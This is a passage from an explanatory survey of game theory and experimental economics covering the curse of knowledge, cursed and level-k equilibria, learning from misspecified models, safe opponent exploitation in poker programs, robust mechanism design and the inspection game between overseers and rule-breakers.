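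Camerer, Loewenstein and Weber (1989), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Economic Settings*, measured the error with money at stake:

1. They gave 51 business students reports on eight real companies, written in early 1980, and asked them to predict each company's earnings per share for that year.
2. They gave other students the same reports with the actual earnings filled in.
3. These informed students had to estimate the first group's average prediction, and earned money for each estimate within 10% of it. Some of them also traded assets that paid a dividend equal to that average.

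An informed student should have ignored the actual earnings when estimating the first group's prediction. If that group predicted $3 on average and the company earned $4, the right estimate was still $3. Camerer and colleagues measured how far estimates moved from the first group's prediction towards the actual figure. A student who said $3.60 would have moved 60% of the way, which is about the average for individuals in Madarász's summary of the results.

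Projection also affects how people judge each other's motives. In an example from Madarász, Alex cooks either fish or meat for Tanya. If he is kind, he tries to cook the one she prefers, but his information about her taste is right only two times in three. If he is selfish, he cooks what he likes himself, which suits her half the time. Before dinner, she thinks he is equally likely to be kind or selfish. The table shows how likely she thinks he is to be kind once she sees the food.

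| | She allows for his poor information | She assumes that he knows her taste |
|---|---|---|
| He cooks what she prefers | 4/7 | 2/3 |
| He cooks the other dish | 2/5 | 0 |
| Average over many dinners | 1/2 | 7/18 |

If Tanya projects her information, she gives Alex too much credit for the right dish and too much blame for the wrong one. The excess blame is larger, so on average she thinks less of him than she should.

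The same thing can happen when someone who knows the outcome reviews a professional's work. A radiologist may miss a small tumour on an X-ray. A year later, a reviewer who knows where the tumour grew can find it easily on the old X-ray, and may conclude that any competent radiologist would have seen it. This is a form of hindsight bias, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. He told people different outcomes of the same uncertain event, and they thought the outcome they heard had been more predictable than others did. Later researchers found hindsight bias in practising judges and in 121 anaesthesiologists who reviewed real medical cases.

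Doctors who expect such reviews can protect themselves in ways that hurt their patients. In Madarász's model, a doctor orders too many tests of the kind a reviewer will see later anyway, such as a second scan of a broken bone. The doctor also avoids tests whose vague results would look like a clear warning once the outcome is known.

*Biases of Others* (Madarász, Danz and Wang, 2014) tested whether people expect to be judged as if they had information they lack. In the experiment, principals had more information than the agents they judged, and exaggerated how far the agents should have acted as if they had it too. The agents' estimates of the principals' beliefs and their choices about how to be paid both showed that they expected this. A later version, *The Biases of Others*, concludes that the typical person projects their own information onto others and thinks that others do the same.

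The agents did not foresee the whole error. Madarász and colleagues attribute this to the agents' own projection, because an agent who doesn't have the information partly assumes that the principal doesn't either. Their estimates of how strongly principals projected and how much of that projection agents failed to foresee were very close, as the explanation requires.

### Ignoring what a choice reveals

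In 1983 Max Bazerman and William Samuelson auctioned jars of coins to students, who did not know how many coins the jars held. Each jar held $8. The students' estimates averaged $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, because the student who overestimated the most was likely to bid the most. Economists call this the winner's curse. To avoid it, a bidder has to realise before bidding that winning will mean the others thought the jar was worth less.

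*Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) attributes the winner's curse to a more general tendency to underestimate how much others' actions depend on what those others know. The company-purchase problem, which Samuelson and Bazerman (1985) used in an experiment, shows this error with only one buyer. A firm is worth anything from 0 to 100 to its owner, with every value equally likely, and only the owner knows the value. The firm is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer, who makes one offer. The owner accepts if the offer is above the firm's value to the owner.

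The buyer's best offer is zero, even though the firm is always worth more to the buyer than to its owner. Suppose the buyer offers 60. The owner will accept only if the firm is worth less than 60 to them, so the firms the buyer can get are worth 30 to their owners on average. They are worth 45 to the buyer, who therefore loses 15 on average. In general, a firm that sells for *b* is worth an average of *b*/2 to its owner and 0.75*b* to the buyer, so the buyer loses an average of 0.25*b* when the owner accepts any positive offer.

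A buyer who forgets that the owner knows the value will calculate differently. The average firm is worth 50 to its owner and 75 to the buyer. The buyer expects an offer of *b* to succeed with probability *b*/100, which is correct, and to bring in a firm worth 75, which is not. The offer then seems to be worth

(*b*/100)(75 − *b*).

The buyer's expected gain is highest at an offer of 37.5, where the buyer expects to gain 14 on average. In fact, the owner accepts that offer 37.5% of the time and the buyer loses an average of 9.4 on each acceptance, so the average loss per offer is about 3.5.

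Eyster and Rabin allow for people who make only part of this mistake. In a cursed equilibrium, every player chooses a best response to a distorted belief about the others. The player believes that another player of type *t* will take action *a* with probability

*χ* · (average probability of *a* over all types) + (1 − *χ*) · (true probability that type *t* takes *a*).

When *χ* is 0, this is Harsanyi's Bayesian equilibrium. When *χ* is 1, the player is "fully cursed" and sees no connection between what others do and what they know. Cursed players still predict correctly how often other players will take each action, but are wrong about which types take it. In the company-purchase problem, a buyer with a *χ* of 0.5 offers 30, not much less than a fully cursed buyer.

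Most of Samuelson and Bazerman's participants offered between 50 and 75, more than even a fully cursed buyer would. Some other error must also have raised their offers, perhaps a general tendency to bid too much. In 1994, Charles Holt and Roger Sherman separated the two explanations in an experiment that changed the range of possible values so that a cursed buyer would offer too much in one case, too little in another and the right amount in a third.

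| Firm's value to its owner | Best offer | Fully cursed offer | Average offer in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 to 6 | 3.00 | 3.56 | 3.78 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 1 to 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.03 |

When values ran from 0.5 to 1, the buyers should have offered enough to buy any firm, because a higher offer attracts better firms. People who ignored this offered too little. Cursedness can explain these low offers, but a general tendency to overbid cannot. In both cases where cursedness matters, though, offers were further from the best offer than it predicts.

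A 1997 auction experiment by Christopher Avery and John Kagel gave a similar result. Two bidders each saw a number between 1 and 4, and the prize was worth the sum of the two. The higher bidder won and paid the lower bid. In equilibrium, a bidder who sees *x* bids 2*x*. A fully cursed bidder bids *x* + 2.5, adding the other bidder's average number to their own. Inexperienced bidders bid about *x* + 2.95 on average, but individual bids varied a lot, and some were higher than the prize could be worth.

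Cursed players also learn too little from silence. A buyer who knows that a seller could have shown a test certificate may still not suspect poor results, because the buyer thinks sellers with good results sometimes stay silent too. Sellers with mediocre results can then stay silent, even without the kind of unawareness that Heifetz and colleagues studied.

### Underrating others' reasoning

The economist Rosemarie Nagel published an experiment in 1995 in which players each picked a number from 0 to 100, and the winner was whoever came closest to two-thirds of the average. If the others choose at random, the average will be about 50 and the best guess is about 33. If the others all reason this way and guess 33, the best guess is 22. In equilibrium everyone guesses 0. Many people guessed numbers near 33 or 22, and hardly anyone guessed 0 at first.

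Economists describe such guesses with the level-*k* models that Strzalecki adapted for the two generals. In these models, as described in *Reasoning about Bounded Reasoning* (Liu and Ziegler, 2025), a level-0 player does something that requires no strategic thought, such as choosing at random. In the classic model, a level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player chooses the best response to level 1, and so on. In the cognitive hierarchy model, players expect a mixture of all the levels below their own. A level-2 player who thinks that 40% of the others are at level 0 and 60% at level 1 expects an average of 40 and guesses 27, instead of the 22 they would guess in the classic model.

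Players above level 0, like the agents with limited nesting in the tiger game, always think they reason more deeply than the others, and some of them must be wrong. But it is often sensible to expect others to reason shallowly. A player who guessed 0 in Nagel's game because equilibrium requires it would have lost to people who based their guesses on what the others would really do.

Liu and Ziegler point out that a "level" can mean two things. A person who guesses 22 may be unable to reason any further, or may be able to but think that others won't. The guess alone does not show which. The difference matters for predicting what the person will do next, because someone who only doubts the others will change their guess on learning that the others are experts.

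*Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) proposes that level-*k* thinking can also produce the winner's curse. A level-1 bidder who thinks the others bid at random will infer nothing about the item's value from winning. One could tell this bidder from a cursed one by asking each to predict the others' bids. The cursed bidder would get the range of bids right, while the level-1 bidder would expect random bids.

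### Lumping different situations together

In a 2005 theory by the economist Philippe Jehiel, people sort situations into groups called analogy classes. They know how others behave on average within each group, but they expect the same behaviour in every situation in it.

For example, suppose a chain store starts a price war against 80% of competitors in large towns and 20% in small ones, and that competitors open equally often in both. A competitor gains 4 if the chain gives way and loses 6 in a price war, so on average it would lose 4 in a large town and gain 2 in a small one. A competitor that lumps the towns together expects a price war half the time and an average loss of 1, so it stays out of both and misses the average gain of 2 in small towns.

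Fully cursed equilibrium results when someone lumps together the different types of another player, such as owners of good firms and owners of bad ones. *The Partially Cursed and the Analogy-based Expectation Equilibrium* (Miettinen, 2009) shows that partly cursed equilibrium also corresponds to a particular way of grouping situations. Lumping also covers cases that cursed equilibrium does not. The competitor's mistake about the chain, for example, does not involve private information, because everyone can see how large a town is.

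### How an error can survive experience

People can keep making these errors because, like the challenger that never attacks, they may never do anything that would reveal the mistake. Drew Fudenberg and David Levine formalized this idea in 1993 as self-confirming equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, every player chooses a best response to their beliefs, and those beliefs are right about everything the player observes. They may be wrong about what would happen if the player did something else.

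A variant of the company-purchase problem with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The owner's value is still anywhere from 0 to 100, but the firm is now worth 40 more to the buyer than to the owner. The best offer is 40. A fully cursed buyer who knows the average value of all firms offers 45.

Now suppose the buyer makes many offers and learns what firms are worth only from the ones she buys. At an offer of 45, those firms are worth 62.5 to her on average, when she expected 90. She still sees no connection between a firm's value and whether its owner accepts, so she concludes that firms in general are worth 62.5 and cuts her offer to half of that, about 31. The firms she buys at this price are worth even less on average, so she lowers her offer again. Her offers fall until they reach 26.7. At that price, the firms she buys are worth 53.3 on average, as she expects, and she keeps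 offering half of that.

With experience, this buyer has gone from offering 5 too much to offering 13.3 too little. All her observations now fit her beliefs. If she offered 60 for a while, she would find that the firms she bought were worth 70 on average. She has no reason to try, because she thinks she would only pay more for the same firms.

If she did try, she would discover the link between price and quality as long as she had given it some probability. Otherwise, her model would be misspecified, and she would just include the new firms in her average. Berk–Nash equilibrium, which Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo defined in 2016, covers this second case. It is partly named after Robert Berk, a statistician who worked out in 1966 what Bayesian learners come to believe when all the models they consider are wrong.

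To find a Berk–Nash equilibrium, one measures how badly each model *m* that a player considers fits what the player sees:

Σ *q*(*y*) · ln[*q*(*y*) / *qₘ*(*y*)].

The sum runs over everything the player might observe. *q*(*y*) is the true probability of observing *y*, given what everyone is doing, and *qₘ*(*y*) is the probability under the model. The sum is zero if the two probabilities match for every observation, and grows as the model's fit gets worse. In equilibrium, each player believes only in the models with the lowest sum among those they consider, and chooses a best response to that belief. The best model they consider may still fit badly, as the challenger's did after it lost 80 of its 100 patrols.

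The other errors can also limit what people learn. Eyster and Rabin suggest that new bidders in an auction may be able to look up past bids, but not what the earlier bidders knew or what the prizes turned out to be worth. They can then predict the bids well and still miss how bids depend on what bidders know. Camerer and colleagues point out that hindsight bias makes people remember their predictions as closer to the outcome than they were. This gives people less reason to change how they predict.

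### Whether stakes, feedback and markets help

Many economists doubted that these errors would matter outside psychology laboratories, where participants often had no money at stake and never found out whether they were right. They expected people whose income depends on their judgments to think harder and learn from their mistakes, and they thought that the people who reason well might set the prices in a market.

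Camerer and colleagues tested whether feedback made people's estimates more accurate. They paid 19 people $1 for each accurate estimate and did not tell them how they had done. They paid 13 others the same amount and told them the right answer after every estimate. Both groups' estimates were too close to the actual earnings, and feedback made no clear difference.

Trading helped more, reducing the bias in people's estimates by about half. According to Madarász, market prices moved only about 30% of the way towards the actual earnings. Traders with less bias were slightly more active, making about 56% of the bids, offers and acceptances. The evidence for the reduction in bias is limited. It comes from two groups of nine traders, who had taken part in market experiments before and studied at a different university from the people who did not trade. The reduction was statistically clear for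 only three of the eight companies.

Feedback did little to help buyers in the company-purchase problem either. In 1991 Sheryl Ball, Bazerman and John Carroll had people play it 20 times and told them their payoff after each round. Average offers fell only from 57 to 55. Unlike the buyer who offered 26.7, these buyers could not have avoided the evidence. Over 20 rounds, someone who always offers 57 can expect to lose money on about eight purchases and profit on about four. Even a buyer who only averaged the value of these purchases, without asking why it was so low, would have cut the offer to about 21. The occasional profits may have led buyers to blame their losses on bad luck.

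Eyster and Rabin found evidence that bidders become less cursed as they take part in more auctions, but *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009) calls the winner's curse robust and persistent in experiments. Researchers have often read studies of companies bidding for oil fields as showing that professionals avoid the curse, but Eyster and Rabin think some of the results hint at the opposite.

People may also learn to avoid information that they can't ignore. Camerer later auctioned the actual earnings figures to traders in a similar experiment. Bids started high but fell to zero after a few rounds, and a few traders offered to pay not to see the figures. But in a 2006 experiment by Loewenstein, Don Moore and Weber, many participants paid for information that lowered their earnings. They had to guess what percentage of other people could spot the difference between two pictures, and the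 right answer was 20%. Paying to see the difference first raised their average guess to 55%, compared with 30% without it.

Letting people watch others act may reduce these errors more than paying them to think harder. In an English auction, the price rises openly and bidders can see when their rivals drop out. Standard theory and cursed equilibrium both predict that sellers will earn more from such auctions than from sealed-bid auctions in which the winner pays their own bid, but a 1996 experiment found that sellers earned less. Eyster and Rabin suggest that bidders understand what a rival's bid reveals better when they can see it than when they have to imagine it beforehand. Their original model cannot capture this difference because it treats a player's plan for the whole game as a single choice. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends the model to games with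 several stages.

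## Choosing well when the model of the other may be wrong

Someone who knows that others make predictable mistakes can exploit those mistakes, but only while the others keep making them. An agent that chooses the best response to its model of the others gets the highest payoff if the model is right, but may lose heavily if it is wrong. It can instead choose an action that does tolerably well whatever the others do.

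Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors has watched an opponent choose rock 60% of the time, and paper and scissors 20% each. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. Paper then scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 a round on average. The safe alternative is to choose among the three at random with equal probability, which averages 0 against anyone.

If the opponent has since moved to scissors, paper loses 1 every round. Let *h* be the probability that the old model still holds. Paper is worth

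0.4*h* − (1 − *h*) = 1.4*h* − 1,

which beats the safe choice only if *h* is above 0.71. A player who knew that scissors was the only other possibility could also choose rock, which breaks even against the old mixture and beats scissors. Paper is then the best choice only if *h* is above 0.83. But a player who doubts an old model rarely knows what has replaced it, and rock would lose every round to an opponent who had moved to paper.

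### Trusting a model part of the way

Rock-paper-scissors is a zero-sum game, meaning that one player's gain is the other's loss. For such games, Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, proposed a compromise called the restricted Nash response:

1. Choose a probability *p* that expresses how far to trust the model.
2. Set up a modified game in which the opponent has to follow the model with probability *p* and can otherwise play as it likes. The player can't see which of these has happened.
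3. Find an equilibrium of the modified game, and use the player's side of it.

This gives an equilibrium strategy of the original game when *p* is 0 and a best response to the model when *p* is 1. The rock-paper-scissors example has one useful strategy between these two.

| Trust in the model (*p*) | Restricted response | Average against the old mixture | Average in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
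| Below 0.56 | Each action one time in three | 0 | 0 |
| 0.56 to 0.83 | Paper two times in three, otherwise rock | 0.27 | −0.33 |
| Above 0.83 | Always paper | 0.40 | −1 |

The middle strategy gives up a third of the possible gain and cuts the worst loss by two-thirds. Johanson and colleagues proved that no strategy with an equally good worst case earns more against the model than a restricted response does. Such a strategy would also do better in the modified game, which is impossible because the restricted response is already a best response there.

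They tested the method on two-player Texas hold'em against seven existing poker programs. To model a program, they typically watched it play 5 million hands and counted its actions. For the restricted responses, they chose *p* so that the worst possible loss was about 100 thousandths of a small bet per hand, compared with 750 for a player who always folds. The table gives results for four of the modelled programs in the same units. "Others" is the average result against the other six programs and a near-equilibrium program. It measures how a response performs when the model describes the wrong opponent.

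| Program modelled | Best response: that program | Others | Restricted response: that program | Others | Near-equilibrium program: that program | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 137 | −167 | 85 | 37 | 36 | 59 |
| A60 | 2,170 | −472 | 582 | 7 | 93 | 51 |
| A80 | 1,048 | −318 | 293 | 11 | 41 | 58 |
| S1399 | 118 | −30 | 112 | 50 | 68 | 54 |

The best responses lost badly to opponents they were not designed for. The restricted responses still won on average, but by less than the near-equilibrium program did, so relying on a wrong model still reduced winnings.

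Best responses won less when the model of the opponent was even slightly wrong. The opponents S1399 and S1239 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 against S1239, while the best response to S1239 won 106. With restricted responses, the same mistake lowered winnings only from 111 to 105.

Using a single *p* means trusting every part of the model equally, although a player may have seen some situations thousands of times and others never. In *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, Johanson and Bowling therefore set the level of trust separately for each decision point.

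### Risking only what the opponent has given away

A restricted response can lose money from the first round. Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation*, found a way to avoid this in repeated zero-sum games, after first conjecturing that it was impossible. The player pays for risks out of "gifts", which are the profits from an opponent's mistakes. Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe the approach, one version of which works like this:

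1. Start with a balance *k* of zero.
2. Before each round, find the best response to the current model, and work out how far its average payoff could fall below the equilibrium payoff in the worst case.
3. If *k* covers that loss, play the best response. Otherwise, play an equilibrium strategy.
4. After the round, add to *k* the average payoff of the chosen strategy against what the opponent did, minus the equilibrium payoff. If some of the opponent's choices were hidden, assume the most damaging ones that fit what the player saw.

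The player's expected total never falls below what equilibrium play guarantees, however many rounds there are and whatever the opponent does.

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, a player using this version never stops mixing evenly, because all three actions do equally well against an even mix and so the opponent cannot make a mistake that yields a gift. Now suppose an opponent who throws too late forfeits the round and loses 1. After one forfeit, *k* is 1, and the player can risk paper once. If the opponent throws rock, *k* rises to 2. If the opponent throws scissors, *k* falls to 0 and the player goes back to mixing evenly.

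An earlier method by McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, adds a little in every round to the amount the player may risk losing. In rock-paper-scissors, it adds 1 in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. On average, the player can lose no more than the sum of these additions, which is about 7.5 over 1,000 rounds.

McCracken and Bowling added this rule to 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, each of which tried to model its opponents. The rule significantly raised the scores of 15 programs and did not significantly lower any. Weak programs gained the most, because their models failed most often.

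Both methods compare the player's results with an exact equilibrium, which nobody can compute for the largest poker games. Jeary and Turrini's version instead guarantees the player at least the worst-case payoff of the approximate strategy they started with.

### Noticing that the opponent has changed

An agent can also trust its model until there is evidence that the opponent has changed. In the rock-paper-scissors example, suppose the opponent may switch from 60% rock to 60% scissors, with the other two actions at 20% each in both cases. Scissors is then evidence of a switch, because it is three times as likely under the new mixture as under the old one. Rock is equally strong evidence against a switch, and paper is equally likely under both mixtures.

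The player can keep a score that starts at 0, rises by 1 after each scissors and falls by 1 after each rock, but never goes below 0. When the score reaches a chosen limit, the player stops using the old model. Statisticians call this a cumulative sum test.

| Limit | Average rounds before a false alarm | Average rounds to notice a real change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 90 | 6.3 |
| 4 | 290 | 8.8 |
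| 5 | 895 | 11.3 |

The times in the last column are based on a score of 0 when the change happens. Until the player notices the change, they lose 0.4 a round by playing paper, so a limit of 4 leads to a total loss of about 3.5 for each real change. A lower limit reduces this loss but makes the player abandon good models more often.

This test needs a guess about the new strategy, but *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes programs that don't. MDP-CL learns a new model from recent play and compares it with the old one. If they differ too much, it discards both and starts learning again. DriftER looks for a rise in its prediction errors. BPR+ detects a drop in its own performance, and stores the old model in case the opponent returns to its earlier strategy.

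MDP-CL and DriftER both assume that the opponent keeps one strategy long enough for them to learn it. An opponent that changes strategy every nine rounds would defeat the test with a limit of 4, because it would often have changed again by the time the player noticed the previous change. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2018) showed this effect in experiments where the learning agent needed to watch several games to judge how cooperative its opponent was. The agent's judgments became less accurate when the opponent changed more often.

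### Checking a strategy before playing it

A rock-paper-scissors player sees everything the opponent does, but a poker player who folds usually keeps their cards hidden, so counting an opponent's actions does not show how they play each hand. According to *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025), existing methods fail to model opponents accurately even in small games against opponents whose strategy never changes.

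Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, therefore separate safety from the quality of the model. Their program works as follows:

1. It counts the opponent's actions in groups of similar situations. It treats a difference from equilibrium as real only if chance is very unlikely to explain it.
2. It builds a model with the smallest differences that fit the evidence.
3. It computes restricted responses to this model for several values of *p*.
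4. For each response, it works out exactly how much the best possible opponent could win from it. It plays a response only if this is within a limit set in advance.

If the model is wrong, the program may earn less, but the opponent still can't win more than the limit on average, because the last step doesn't use the model.

Li and Huang tested the program in Leduc hold'em, a tiny form of poker, with a limit of 0.15 chips a hand. It played 800 hands against each of 24 opponents, and by the end was winning an average of 0.21 chips a hand. A program that used the same model but played the best response half the time won 0.23. But a well-informed opponent could have won 2.04 chips a hand from that program, more than 13 times the limit.

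In another test, the opponent played badly at first and then switched to the best counter-strategy. The program lost an average of 0.009 chips a hand with the limit and 1.25 without it.

The program's caution reduces its winnings. A player who knew every opponent's strategy would have won 1.17 chips a hand, over five times as much as the program. Half of the opponents, 12 in all, had only small weaknesses spread over many decisions. The program found something to exploit in just one of them within 800 hands, and in seven within 5,000. The exact check also limits the method to games small enough for a computer to solve.

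*SafeAdapt-Poker* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a program a limited allowance for departing from a safe strategy over a whole session. Before each departure, the program estimates how much it might lose now and how much it could gain by saving the allowance for later. If recent play looks too different from earlier play, it returns to the safe strategy. In tests designed to reward patience, the program took 78% of the valuable late opportunities, compared with 63% for a version that considered only the present hand. Like Li and Huang, Hu and colleagues used simulated opponents in Leduc hold'em, so neither result shows how well such programs would do against people.

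### Choices that work whatever the others know

An agent with a dominant strategy does not need a model of the others, because that strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the others do. The best-known example is bidding one's true value in a second-price auction, where bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid.

Suppose a painting is worth £100 to a bidder in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. Bidding £110 instead of £100 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between the two, and she then pays more than the painting is worth to her. Bidding £90 changes the result only when the highest rival bid is between £90 and £100, and she then misses a profitable purchase. So she should bid £100, however much the others know about the painting or about her. If winners paid their own bids, she would want to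 bid just above her strongest rival, and would have to guess that rival's bid.

This only works if she knows what the painting is worth to her. In Avery and Kagel's auction experiment, each bidder saw one number and the prize was worth the sum of the two, so its value depended on what the other bidder knew. No strategy is dominant, but it is an ex post equilibrium for both to bid twice their own number, which means neither would want to change their bid even after learning what the other had seen. If the numbers are 3 and 2, the first bidder wins a prize worth 5 and pays the second bidder's bid of 4. The second could win only by paying at least 6.

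In an ex post equilibrium, a player does not need to know what the others know, but must still predict how they will use it. The inexperienced bidders in that experiment bid about 2.95 more than the number they saw. Someone who saw a 2 and made the equilibrium bid of 4 would beat an inexperienced bidder who saw a 1 and bid about 3.95, and would pay that amount for a prize worth 3.

These ideas also help people who write rules for others, such as auction organisers. In 2005, the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris asked when a rule would work whatever the participants believed about each other. They proved that in many settings, including those where the designer can freely set payments, a rule can do so only if everyone truthfully reporting their information is an ex post equilibrium. If each participant's payoff depends only on their own information, telling the truth must be a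 dominant strategy.

Such robustness can be expensive. Suppose a fence costs £100 and each of two neighbours values it at £70. Honesty is a dominant strategy if the fence is built whenever their reported values add up to at least £100, and each neighbour then pays £100 minus the other's report. Neither can change their own price by lying. But each pays only £30, so someone else must pay the remaining £40. A designer who knew what probabilities each neighbour assigned to the other's possible values could write a rule under which the neighbours always paid the full cost. However, that rule might fail if the designer was wrong about those beliefs, and the neighbours might not both agree to take part.

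In other cases, robust rules can achieve almost nothing. Jehiel and three colleagues showed in 2006 that when each person's private information has several parts and also affects how much others value the outcome, usually the only rules that pass Bergemann and Morris's test are ones that ignore what people report.

### Waiting, probing, asking and steps that can be undone

An agent that doubts its model can often put off the full decision. Suppose the challenger gains 4 by attacking a weak rival and loses 6 by attacking a strong one, and thinks there is a 70% chance that the rival is weak. Attacking at once is worth 1 on average. The table compares this with four alternatives, using invented numbers.

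| Alternative | Average payoff | Better than attacking at once if |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for certain news of the rival's strength | 2.8*s*, where *s* is the chance that the opportunity lasts until then | *s* is above 36% |
| Pay 0.5 for a probe that reveals the rival's strength | 2.3 − 7*r*, where *r* is the chance that the probe leads a weak rival to arm before the attack | *r* is below 19% |
| Ask someone whose answers are right with probability *a* | 4.6*a* − 1.8 | *a* is above 61% |
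| Send a small force that can withdraw, and that gains 3 from a weak rival | 2.1 − 0.3*L*, where *L* is the loss to a strong rival | *L* is below 3.7 |

Waiting is best when news will arrive anyway and the opportunity is likely to last. It works badly if the rival will use the time to arm. Waiting with no prospect of news gains nothing and leaves the challenger with older information.

Probing makes sense when the challenger cannot get the answer any other way and the answer could change its decision. A probe is more useful if the challenger will face the same rival many times, because it can reuse the answer.

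But probes can also go on too long. Li and Huang tested a program that tried out a possible weakness in one hand out of ten, and exploited it fully only once the trials had clearly made money. Against three opponents, it never gathered enough evidence and lost up to 0.068 chips a hand overall. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) limits the loss from each probe by allowing only probes whose worst-case average stays above a fixed floor.

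Asking usually takes the least effort, but the answer is useful only if the other party has reason to tell the truth. A teammate will normally answer honestly. A weak rival will claim to be strong, as in Fearon's account of war, so its answer may be uninformative. By asking, the challenger also reveals to the rival what it doesn't know.

A reversible step makes sense when waiting has serious drawbacks and there is no quick way to learn more. For example, a company might rent a shop for six months before buying one. It starts earning immediately and learns how competitors respond, but it must be able to leave. If competitors know it can leave easily, they may also fight harder to drive it out.

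### Whether worst-case reasoning is too cautious

In the rock-paper-scissors competition that McCracken and Bowling used, a player that chose at random came 20th out of 25. No program could beat this equilibrium strategy on average, but it also won nothing from the many programs with weaknesses. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, similarly call equilibrium strategies in general overly conservative against opponents of limited rationality.

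The worst case may also be very unlikely. An opponent can inflict the largest possible loss only by finding the perfect counter-strategy, which in poker might take millions of hands. Davis (2015) notes that measuring a strategy by its worst case ignores how likely that case is, and cites extensive evidence that this measure can poorly predict results against actual opponents.

One way to use a model that may be wrong is to trust it only partly. A restricted response can earn much of the available profit with a fraction of the risk, as the middle strategy in rock-paper-scissors does. Another way is to relax the definition of safety. In large games, even strategies that don't try to exploit anyone have weaknesses, so *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (2024) defines adapting to an opponent as safe if it doesn't make a strategy easier to exploit than it already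 was.

With regret-based methods, a player does not have to decide in advance how much to trust its model. Regret is the difference between what the player earned and what it would have earned by sticking to one alternative throughout. A program can treat "follow the model" and "play safe" as two advisers, and follow each more often the better its advice has done so far. As McCracken and Bowling explain, a method called Hedge keeps expected regret below √(2*T* ln *K*) after *T* rounds with *K* advisers. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, that is at most about 37 after 1,000 rounds with two advisers, or 0.037 a round, so on average the player does nearly as well as if it had followed the better adviser throughout.

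In rock-paper-scissors, the range of payoffs is twice as wide, so the limit is about 74 over 1,000 rounds. McCracken and Bowling's method limits the loss to 7.5, but only compared with playing safe. It does not guarantee that the player will do nearly as well as they would by following a good model.

Outside zero-sum games, worst-case reasoning can be absurdly cautious. A driver who assumed that other drivers wanted to hit her would never drive. Damer and Gini designed a method for non-zero-sum games that considers the prediction of what the other player will do, the chance that the other player will instead respond to one's own strategy, and the worst case. The agent balances these according to its confidence in the prediction and how much risk it will accept.

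Regret is also a less reliable guide in these games because it treats the other player's past moves as fixed. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, defecting would have earned more than cooperating in every past round, whatever the other player did. A player who follows a regret-based method will therefore learn to defect, even against a partner who would have cooperated for as long as the player did.

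## What an overseer knows, and what the overseen believe about it

An overseer is an agent with the power to check, correct or stop another agent. What it should do depends on what it thinks the other agent is doing, and the other agent's choice depends on what it thinks the overseer will check or can see. For example, a tax office can audit only some returns, and a taxpayer tempted to cheat does not know which ones it will choose.

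### The inspection game

In the simplest model, a person decides whether to break a rule and an overseer decides at the same time whether to inspect. The person gains 1 from an undetected violation and loses 4 from one that the overseer finds. The overseer loses 1 by inspecting but gains 5 if the inspection finds a violation, for a net gain of 4. The person's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Inspect | Do not inspect |
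|---|---|---|
| Violate | −4, 4 | 1, 0 |
| Comply | 0, −1 | 0, 0 |

No definite pair of choices is stable. If the overseer always inspected, the person would comply, so the overseer would stop inspecting, and then the person would violate. The equilibrium is therefore in mixed strategies. If the overseer inspects with probability *q*, a violation is worth

(1 − *q*) − 4*q* = 1 − 5*q*,

which is zero when *q* is 0.2. If the person violates with probability *p*, an inspection is worth 5*p* − 1, which is zero when *p* is also 0.2. Violations and inspections therefore each happen 20% of the time. With many people and many inspectors, this can simply mean that one person in five breaks the rule and inspectors check one case in five.

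Each side's rate makes the *other* side indifferent, so it depends on the other side's payoffs.

| Change to the example | Violations | Inspections |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| A detected violation costs 9 instead of 4 | 20% | 10% |
| Complying earns 0.5 instead of 0 | 20% | 10% |
| Finding a violation is worth 10 instead of 5 | 10% | 20% |
| An inspection costs 0.5 instead of 1 | 10% | 20% |

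A higher penalty halves the number of inspections but does not change the number of violations. The same is true of a reward for good behaviour. Reducing violations requires changing what inspectors gain or lose.

*The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) argues that police, unlike the weather, respond to what people plan to do. Someone deciding whether to carry an umbrella can take the chance of rain as given, but someone considering a crime can't treat policing the same way. Tsebelis, a political scientist, called the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as if he were alone on his island until he found a footprint.

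He accepted that a higher penalty may work for a while. In the example, it would go like this:

1. The penalty rises from 4 to 9 while the overseer still inspects 20% of the time. A violation is now worth 0.8 − 1.8 = −1, so people comply.
2. Inspections stop finding anything, so the overseer makes fewer of them.
3. Once the overseer inspects less than 10% of the time, violations pay again and people go back to them.

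Tsebelis argued that drivers and police officers could reach the equilibrium without working it out, if each kept switching to whatever had recently worked better for them. He also showed that the equilibrium is nearly the same if each side is slightly unsure of the other's payoffs.

### When a higher penalty does work

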